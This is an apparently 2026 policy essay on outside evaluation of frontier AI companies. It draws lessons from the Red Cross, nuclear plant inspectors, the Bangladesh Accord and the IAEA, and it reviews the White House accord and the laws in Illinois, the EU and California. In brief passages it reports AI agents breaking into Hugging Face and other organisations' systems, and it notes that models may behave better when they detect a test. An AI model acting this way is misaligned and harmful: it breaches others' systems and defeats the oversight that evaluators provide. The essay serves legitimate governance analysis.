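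Alfour's deeper complaint concerns the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about nearly everything else. In that situation, Alfour thinks, a company should have to show that its research won't kill everyone before it carries on. Evaluation reverses this. The company carries on by default, and outsiders have to show that a particular model is dangerous, using whatever access the company allows. (Alfour advises ControlAI, a campaign group, and has suggested that donors fund it instead of evaluators, so there is some self-interest on this side too.)

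Others make related criticisms without wanting to abolish evaluation. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in a Yale law journal, observe that the firms that sell AI help design the evaluations, which serve at once as marketing, a tool of governance, and evidence for or against regulation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

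Defenders of evaluation reasonably answer that laws need somebody to carry them out, and that a legislature is more likely to require testing if competent testers already exist. This has begun to happen: *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that third-party evaluation now appears in the European code of practice and in an Illinois law. Apollo's design also puts some of the burden back on developers, who have to state and support the claims. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that ignoring evaluations would be foolish, because they have repeatedly shown that AI could do things that confident people had said it couldn't.

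The best evidence on whether companies respond to evaluators' findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation groups from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response and linked it to the finding. Forty of the 211 had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action.

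Those numbers support Alfour's first point quite strongly. A company that fixes a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as not responding, so the numbers don't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. But outsiders can't give companies credit for fixes that nobody mentions. Some findings clearly do lead to changes. After METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in October, OpenAI widened its coverage. But the larger changes this year, such as slowing down reinforcement learning, followed incidents.

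Whether endorsements do net harm depends on how people respond to them. In the opening example, suppose customers take precautions that halve the damage from an unsafe model, but drop them for any endorsed model. With no watchdog, the 200 unsafe models do as much damage as 100 would without precautions. The lenient watchdog endorses 160 unsafe models, which then do their full damage. This is worse than having no watchdog, even if every faulted model disappears from the market. The stricter watchdog endorses only 80 unsafe models, which is a modest improvement on 100 if the faulted models disappear.

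So Alfour is right about weak watchdogs whose endorsements people believe. The danger is much smaller when a watchdog publishes criticisms and endorses nothing, as METR and its peers mostly do. Even then, a company can cite the existence of an inquiry to deflect scrutiny. OpenAI did something like this when it referred a congressman partly to METR's report, although Congress drew much of the material for its next questions from the same report.

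Better tests won't settle the argument over the burden of proof. If developers had to show that the chance of an unsafe model was below 1%, neither a watchdog that caught 60% of unsafe models nor anyone else could currently help them do it. Such a rule would therefore amount to a pause in development. Alfour would welcome that and many others wouldn't, but it is a decision for governments. It is fair to ask evaluators not to prejudge that decision by calling a model safe merely because they found no danger.

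### Endorsing a model, a practice or a company

A watchdog's endorsement could apply to any of these, and present methods support them very unequally.

| Subject | A claim a watchdog might endorse | Can present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | "In October, staff responded to every severe alert within 30 minutes" | Yes, with full records and a check that the records are genuine |
| Model | "This model is safe to release" | No; evaluators can support narrower claims about what specified tests failed to bring out |
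| Company | "This company manages its risks well" | No; it would cover unreleased models, future decisions and dangers nobody has thought of |

Practices are easiest to check because an examiner can often do it by counting. Staff might act differently while auditors are watching, but the records of last month's alerts existed before anyone asked for them. The main weakness is that a company can follow a practice faithfully without getting any benefit from it. Responding to every alert within 30 minutes achieves nothing if the monitor misses the serious cases, so a watchdog that endorses the response times should also say whether it tested the monitor.

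A watchdog can fault a model with much more confidence than it can endorse one, because a single demonstrated danger is enough to fault it. UK AISI judged early in its work that the science was not advanced enough for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe, and in September 2026 Cotra still called the science of losing control of AI "nascent".

Even a narrow endorsement of a model can depend on a company practice, such as security, that the evaluators may never have examined. If evaluators fail to make a model dangerous using tools that ordinary users lack, such as further training, they may be confident that the public can't misuse it. That conclusion no longer holds if someone steals the weights, because the thief has the same tools and unlimited time.

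An endorsement of a whole company would be the most useful kind to an insurer or a minister, but the evidence supports it least. Although Brundage and colleagues propose audits of practices across a company, they warn against inferring too much about the whole from the parts an auditor saw. Until the higher assurance levels become feasible, a watchdog could publish a dated list of the practices it endorses, those it faults and those it couldn't examine. A company could still quote only the flattering entries, so the watchdog should let a company use its name only if the company publishes the full list.

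## How well have private watchdogs worked in other industries?

Evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, so evidence about how watchdogs perform over the long run has to come from other fields. The Gujarat trial and the Enron scandal showed the danger of letting companies choose their own auditors. None of the four bodies in this section lets the people it inspects choose a more lenient inspector, but that hasn't always been enough to make oversight effective.

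The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners in wartime. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates American nuclear plants. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh inspected clothing factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA is a treaty body, so its record shows what legal backing adds.

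| Body | How it gets in | What it publishes | If people ignore it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | A treaty mandate, or negotiation | Very little about what it finds in prisons | It can enlist other governments and, as a last resort, go public | Stopped some abuses in Iraq quickly, but not those at Abu Ghraib |
| INPO | Membership, which insurers favour | No reports on individual plants | Other chief executives apply pressure; the regulator can close the plant | Plants run far better; years of warnings failed at Peach Bottom |
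| Bangladesh Accord | Clothing brands' power over their suppliers | Inspection reports and repair plans for each factory | Brands must stop buying from the factory | Factories repaired most hazards within five years |
| IAEA | Agreements with states under a treaty | General conclusions; details go to governments | Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council | Missed Iraq's weapons programme before 1991; right about Iraq in 2003 |

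### The Red Cross at Abu Ghraib

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private organisation in Geneva, but its mandate comes from the states that signed the Geneva Conventions, as it explains in its online casebook. In 2003 it visited 469,648 detainees in 1,923 places across about 80 countries, according to its press statement *Iraq* (2004).

The International Committee of the Red Cross sets the same conditions for prison visits everywhere. Its delegates must be able to see every prisoner within their mandate, talk in private with any they choose, and visit them again. The authorities must also tell them about arrests, transfers and releases. In return, the delegates keep their findings confidential.

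Some AI evaluators have accepted weaker terms than the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) requires for its prison visits. A prisoner doesn't need the camp commander's approval to talk to an ICRC delegate, whereas Apollo's staff at OpenAI can speak freely only with employees the company has approved. But private interviews don't protect people from retaliation afterwards. One prisoner in Iraq said his interrogators beat him more when he told them he would complain to the ICRC.

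The ICRC has practical reasons for keeping quiet. Officials speak more candidly in private, and a government that expects public criticism may not let delegates in. But the ICRC's promise of confidentiality is conditional. *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), which updated guidelines from 1981, describes what the organization may do when private complaints fail. It can discreetly ask another government to use its influence. It can also announce that its talks with an authority are going badly, without giving details of what it found. It will publicly condemn violations only if they are major and either repeated or likely to recur, its delegates saw them or have reliable evidence of them, private efforts have failed, and publicity would help the people affected.

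Between March and November 2003, delegates from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made about 29 visits to 14 places where the American-led coalition held people in Iraq. The *Report of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2004) describes what they found and how the coalition responded to their complaints that year. Some complaints worked quickly. On 1 April the ICRC told an adviser to the British commander about ill-treatment at the Umm Qasr camp, and interrogators there immediately stopped the systematic use of hoods and plastic handcuffs. In July it sent the coalition about 50 allegations of ill-treatment in a military intelligence section at Baghdad airport. The coalition closed the section soon afterwards, and ill-treatment of that group of prisoners fell sharply or stopped.

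Other complaints achieved much less. In May the ICRC sent a memorandum based on more than 200 allegations. The only improvement it could report was that foreign prisoners no longer had to wear wristbands marked "terrorist".

In mid-October delegates visited the isolation section of Abu Ghraib prison, where they found prisoners naked in empty, completely dark concrete cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and the intelligence officer in charge said this was "part of the process".

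The Red Cross's complaints were then delayed or lost in the chain of command. *All Red Cross Reports Now to Go Through Miller* (Rhem, 2004) says American commanders told the Senate in May 2004 that a report from the previous November had gone to Brigadier General Karpinski, who led the military police brigade implicated in the abuse. They also said that a July 2003 report never reached the headquarters of General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, and that a February 2004 report did not reach him until May.

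Another general told senators that the military had no idea of the scale of the abuse until 13 January, when a soldier gave investigators copies of incriminating photographs, according to *Officer Says Army Tried to Curb Red Cross Visits to Prison*. He also said that delegates had returned to the prison earlier that month and indicated that conditions had improved. The public learned of the abuse in late April, when CBS broadcast some of the photographs. On 7 May, the Wall Street Journal published long extracts from the ICRC's report, and the ICRC's president said he was "profoundly disturbed" that they had been published without its consent, according to the ICRC (2004).

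The ICRC's own rules arguably allowed it to speak out that winter. The violations were serious and repeated, and its delegates had seen some of them. It was less clear that private efforts had failed, since conditions had improved in January. It was also less clear that publicity would help the prisoners, since it could have put later visits at risk. Staying quiet was defensible, although some prisoners may have suffered longer because of it.

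METR faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, because it might lose access to several developers if a report angers one of them. But the ICRC keeps quiet for the sake of prisoners, who need its delegates to come back. Many of the people AI puts at risk are members of the public, who can't take precautions against a danger they haven't heard about. Delay is also more harmful with AI. Six months passed between the October visit and the broadcast, while the main attack on Hugging Face was over within days.

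AI evaluators could easily copy the ICRC's intermediate step by announcing that a company isn't answering their questions, without revealing any of its secrets. They should also agree in advance who will receive their private reports, and it shouldn't be the manager whose work they criticise. Transluce, which can report directly to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is a good example.

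### Nuclear operators and Peach Bottom

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Many people in the industry had already concluded, within weeks of the accident, that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety, one of INPO's leaders recalled in a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

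The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants against standards that go beyond the legal minimum. In 1991 it was visiting each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. INPO has no legal authority over the utilities and doesn't publish its findings. It relies on the utilities' chief executives, who take part themselves and can see how their plants compare with others. Even executives who don't mind displeasing an inspector may not want to look careless in front of the heads of other utilities. Claims Journal (2010) credits INPO's success to this involvement and to its harsh but private reviews.

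The executives also have a financial reason to care about each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own insurance, every reactor owner has to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO much more effective than the regulator, says the plants insure one another and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. At least one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to share every INPO evaluation with it as a condition of insurance.

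All these pressures were tested at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to a member of the owner's board. Austin (1988) sent the letter to the regulator on the company's behalf. INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive about poor standards, sent a team back to check on progress, and travelled to Philadelphia to raise his concerns in person. In autumn 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

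On 31 March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. This had gone on for at least five months, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), so it must have begun at about the time INPO raised the grade, or earlier. INPO had correctly identified lax supervision but hadn't discovered how bad it was. Operators presumably stay awake when inspectors are in the room, much as an AI model may behave better when it detects a test.

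Six General Electric engineers exposed the problem. The company that ran Peach Bottom had hired them to make its operators more professional. They told its management first, then went to the regulator when nothing improved. Inspectors had warned of serious problems at both Peach Bottom and Abu Ghraib, but it took insiders to force action. This makes it more worrying that employees of AI developers don't know what they may safely tell an evaluator.

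The shutdown didn't immediately make the company more receptive. When INPO's team presented more problems that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. The company also refused to show INPO its internal investigation until Pate insisted. Interviews from the investigation included claims that operators had played video games and thrown paper balls in the control room, and that everyone there had once been asleep at the same time.

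In January 1988 Pate took the case to the board. He blamed corporate management and asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the regulator. Both of the company's top executives left that year. Appealing to the board seems to have been INPO's most effective step, but it came more than three years after the first warning, when the plant had already been shut for nine months.

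The regulator fined the company a record $1.25 million and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown had cost about $250 million by the time the regulator allowed a restart in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The shutdown therefore cost about 200 times as much as the fine, and only the regulator could impose it.

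INPO's broader record is good. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they had spent three years above 90%. Regulation and the operators' own experience, among other things, also changed over those decades, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But there have been narrow escapes. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

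Secrecy has also kept some information from the public. The regulator's inspectors may read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but they can't take copies away or base enforcement on the evaluations. The GAO found that over two years the regulator had dropped about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the regulator also reduced some of its own inspections because INPO was doing similar ones. Retire Nine Mile One (1990), a local campaign group, objected to a utility-funded body taking over part of the monitoring.

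That objection has become relevant again because Ho Nieh, who chairs the regulator, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. He told Camacho that INPO is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh worked at INPO as a loaned executive from June 2024 until he returned to the regulator, according to Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, so he knows INPO well but is hardly a neutral judge of it.

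New companies are also harder to persuade to join. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. A former official of the regulator told Camacho that such companies question anything that doesn't directly help them make money. A voluntary AI watchdog would probably have the same difficulty recruiting new companies, even if all of today's leading developers join.

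AI developers share one of the utilities' motives, since a disaster at one company could easily bring restrictions on all of them. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its "lowest-performing members", according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act requires AI developers to pay for one another's accidents.

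Suppose five developers agreed to split the cost of any accident equally, and one of them caused $10 billion of damage. Each would pay $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to care how safely the other four operate. However, the careless company would pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion, which weakens its own reason to be careful. Sharing the cost therefore helps only if the members can inspect one another and penalise carelessness. Under a fairer design, the responsible company would pay a large first part and the group would split the rest.

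Competition is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they could explain how to prevent a fault without losing customers. An AI developer that explains how it fixed a training problem may help a rival catch up. Nuclear plants also change slowly, so an INPO grade can stay informative for a year or more. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

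The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling favored having the oil industry police itself, but only alongside government oversight. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) concluded that the industry wouldn't adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone couldn't reduce it as far as possible. Peach Bottom supports both conclusions, because the regulator had the power to close the plant but INPO better understood why it was failing.

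### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories. On 23 April 2013 large cracks appeared in it. A bank and the shops on the lower floors closed, but managers ordered the garment workers back the next morning. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

Private auditors had visited some of the factories in Rana Plaza, in Bangladesh, before the building collapsed in 2013. TÜV Rheinland, which grew out of the German boiler inspection associations, had audited one of them, and the French inspection company Bureau Veritas had audited another for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. These were social audits, which cover matters such as child labour, working hours and fire exits. Nobody had hired the auditors to calculate whether the columns could support the upper floors and the heavy generators on them.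 The owner had added some of those floors without proper permission. When victims sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario, the courts dismissed the claims, partly because the auditors had never agreed to inspect the structure.

A factory could truthfully say that it had passed an inspection while its building was close to collapse. An AI company could make a similar claim if an evaluator had tested a model's answers but not how the company monitors the agents it uses internally. A disclaimer about what an inspection left out helps only those who read the report, and the workers at Rana Plaza, who most needed to know about the danger, would never have seen the audits.

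In May 2013 clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement that eventually covered more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. The brands paid for it roughly in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh. An independent chief inspector ran the inspections, and the Accord published the results and a repair plan for each factory.

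Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke the agreement. They brought two cases, and one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

By autumn 2014 the Accord's engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. They found problems in every factory and recommended suspending work in 17 buildings because of the danger. When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the original inspections, by the Accord's own count. Most factories still had repairs to finish, often long after the deadline.

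It is unclear how much of this depended on the Accord's legal force. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival scheme whose members included Walmart and Gap, gave unions no comparable power over the brands. But when it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. The two schemes' figures aren't strictly comparable, because each scheme measured its own progress and they covered different factories. But both used proper engineering inspections and cut off suppliers that wouldn't cooperate. The threat of losing customers may have mattered more to factory owners than the unions' right to sue brands, though that right probably did more to keep the brands committed after the news coverage faded.

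Factory owners also resented foreign brands and unions controlling the Accord's inspections, and the Bangladeshi government wanted to take them over. After a long court dispute, a local council took on the work in 2020, seven years after the Accord began. Factory owners sat on the council's board alongside brands and unions, which gave them a share of control over the inspections of their own factories.

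In AI, large corporate customers and suppliers of computing power could play the role that brands played in the garment industry. Karnofsky's idea of giving endorsed developers better access to chips would work this way. But a garment factory in Bangladesh usually needed its foreign buyers more than they needed it, whereas a frontier developer has few rivals and many customers, so one customer threatening to leave will have little effect. A group of large customers acting together might do better.

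Engineers also knew before they arrived what made a building safe. They could calculate the load on a column, replace a collapsible gate with a fire door, and return to check that the door was still there. AI evaluators can check a few narrow practices in a similar way, such as how quickly staff respond to alerts. But they have no equivalent of a building code for a model's tendency to deceive people, so they couldn't report what share of such tendencies had been fixed, as the Accord did with its 85% figure for repairs.

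### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the IAEA, whose name Karnofsky adapted for his imaginary IAIA. The private bodies lack this kind of power. The IAEA also has fairly settled measures, such as treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb.

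Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked the material a country had declared. About twice a year they visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, to account for its research reactor fuel. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found that none of it was missing. But Iraq had been secretly working for years on ways to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at the same centre. It had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the fuel the inspectors were counting.

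The inspectors had done the job their rules gave them. The agency had the right to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but had never used it to look for undeclared sites. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph a convoy carrying enrichment equipment. That September, they held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team wouldn't give up documents it had found.

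The agency then changed its rules. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. When it demanded one in North Korea the following year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare much more, including the manufacture of key equipment and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of undeclared nuclear material.

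More than 140 countries have brought the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol into force, but each country has to agree to it separately. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021. A treaty means countries face more serious consequences for shutting inspectors out, but the agency still needs governments to impose them.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 with broad powers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators later confirmed that Iraq hadn't restarted the programme. The inspectors had the access they needed and reached the right answer, but governments that had already made up their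 minds didn't act on it.

The failure before 1991 is the more useful warning for AI because AI evaluators also mostly examine what a company shows them, which may not include its most dangerous model. The best protection is to check whether the company has shown evaluators everything relevant, as METR and Redwood did on a small scale at OpenAI. Compute accounting could make this check possible for a whole company.

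The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on physical evidence. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which are also hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that someone can copy in hours and run on far fewer machines. An AI inspector who arrives six months late may find no physical trace of it. The IAEA also took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program to adopt the Additional Protocol, and AI evaluators can't count on having that long to correct a mistake in their rules.

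## Should governments license, compel or replace private watchdogs?

INPO could grade a nuclear plant, but only the regulator could shut it down. No regulator yet has that power over American AI companies, but a government could give their evaluators more backing in several ways. It can ask companies to promise to hire outside auditors, as six did at the White House in September 2026. It can require audits by law, as Illinois will under SB 315. It can license private bodies (independent verification organisations, or IVOs) to check developers. Or it can supervise an industry body that tests models itself, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

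| Arrangement | Who selects the examiner | Who sets the standard | Who can demand access | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody | The company's board is supposed to see that staff fix the problem |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | Mostly the company, in its own safety framework | The auditor, under the act | The state attorney general can seek fines for breaches of the act |
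| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company, though the European Commission can appoint experts of its own | The code, which independent experts drafted | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Licensed verifiers | The company, from a list of licensed bodies | The government or the verifier, depending on the version | The verifier, as a condition of certification | The company loses its certificate and whatever came with it |
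| FINRA-style body | The body itself | The body, under federal supervision | The body, by consent at first and later by law | Once testing is compulsory, the model can't enter the American market |

Companies choose their own examiners under most of these arrangements, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

### Six companies promise

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI) with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they stay within bounds, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works,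 and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three and make sure somebody fixes the problems.

The last layer is better than it may look, because an auditor under the accord could go to the board from the beginning. INPO warned Peach Bottom's managers for more than three years and got its clearest result only when its president wrote to the board.

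The accord quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has an outside auditor check whether a developer's controls "are operating as intended". This test is weak because the company decides what it intends. A developer could pass with a monitor that reads one in every thousand agent transcripts, as long as the monitor was designed to read that many and does so reliably.

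The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text mentions that laws might eventually follow. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

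The promises also had no dates for two months, until officials and the signatories agreed a timetable at a meeting on 3 December. SpaceX now represented xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

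A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would check, so the first contracts will probably be either very vague or very narrow. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive a report in 2028, show it to nobody outside the company, and still have met every deadline so far.

The accord doesn't define an auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it has no rules on who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that reviews controls it helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but she is right about the gap. It is also unclear whether a company has "hired"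 an evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR, and it would be a pity if the wording pushed companies towards paid consultants instead.

Breaking the promise has few certain consequences. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October that it would not accept late reports of incidents, weak remedies or attempts to avoid blame. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

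One existing law that might matter is American consumer law, which forbids deceptive claims. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, but the law would not penalize a company for commissioning a weak audit and describing it accurately.

I still think the accord is worth having, mainly because of the companies that had no embedded evaluators before it. Anthropic and OpenAI would have outsiders at work this winter even without it, but Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia have now at least agreed to hire some. The public can judge the result in January by counting how many of the six companies have named their auditor, published the scope of the work and said who will see the report.

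### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most capable models. Its definitions closely follow those in California's SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

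The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). If a developer uses most of 2028 for its first annual audit, the public could wait until about the end of that year for any result, some two and a half years after agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

The same companies must also publish a safety framework, send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The summaries of internal use are valuable because tests of public products would miss models like the one behind most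 of the Hugging Face attack.

The Illinois act requires each developer it covers to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, mainly to verify that it follows its own safety protocols. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. An Illinois auditor will therefore have legal backing for its requests for documents, which METR lacks at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

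But the developer writes the protocols. The act requires a framework to address certain subjects, including cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and internal use, but the developer can promise very little about each. A developer that commits to having a person review every severe alert within 30 minutes, and manages it 97% of the time, has a breach for its auditor to report. One that commits to reviewing alerts "in a timely manner" and takes two days probably doesn't. A lawyer who expects an annual audit will therefore advise the more careful developer to write its next framework more vaguely.

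Publication limits this a little, because campaigners and journalists can compare frameworks and complain about empty ones. A better solution would be for the state to set minimum commitments, such as a maximum time for reviewing a severe alert, and have auditors check those as well.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a violation, and private citizens can't sue, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*. That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just exceeds the threshold, and 0.006% for one with revenue of $50 billion. An unfavorable audit would do more damage than the fine, through publicity or by reaching a customer who was about to sign a contract.

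SB 315 also lets the developer choose its auditor, as in the design that failed in Gujarat. Making audits compulsory there ensured that reports were written, but not that they were honest. Illinois should decide before January 2028 whether someone other than the developer should assign the auditor.

### California, New York and the European Union

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Illinois with California and New York, whose laws require no outside audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but they may report that none did. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a shorter incident-reporting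 deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the Californian approach. It argues that lawmakers risk fixing bad rules in place if they act before they have enough evidence, and acting too late if they wait for it. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by letting companies design and explain their own precautions, while giving state bodies some power to check the companies' claims. This is a good case for starting with disclosure, but a weaker one for stopping there after a year in which several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems. The report itself says that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation.

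The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but lets developers choose how to comply. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to using independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions: when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

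The Commission can do more than American regulators can if it isn't satisfied. From August 2026 the act lets it demand access to a model, evaluate it, appoint independent experts to help, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum for a violation in Illinois. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act still applies to it. Of the laws now in force, this comes closest to backing an evaluator the way the nuclear regulator backed INPO, though the power to demand access helps only if officials are willing to use it against large American companies.

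### Licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious division of work. A government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch between them. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's goals. Officials would check the results and could withdraw a licence.

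A ministry that has to write a rule for every new training method will fall behind, and it can't match AI companies' salaries. A private regulator could recruit specialists, build its own testing software and change its rules in a week.

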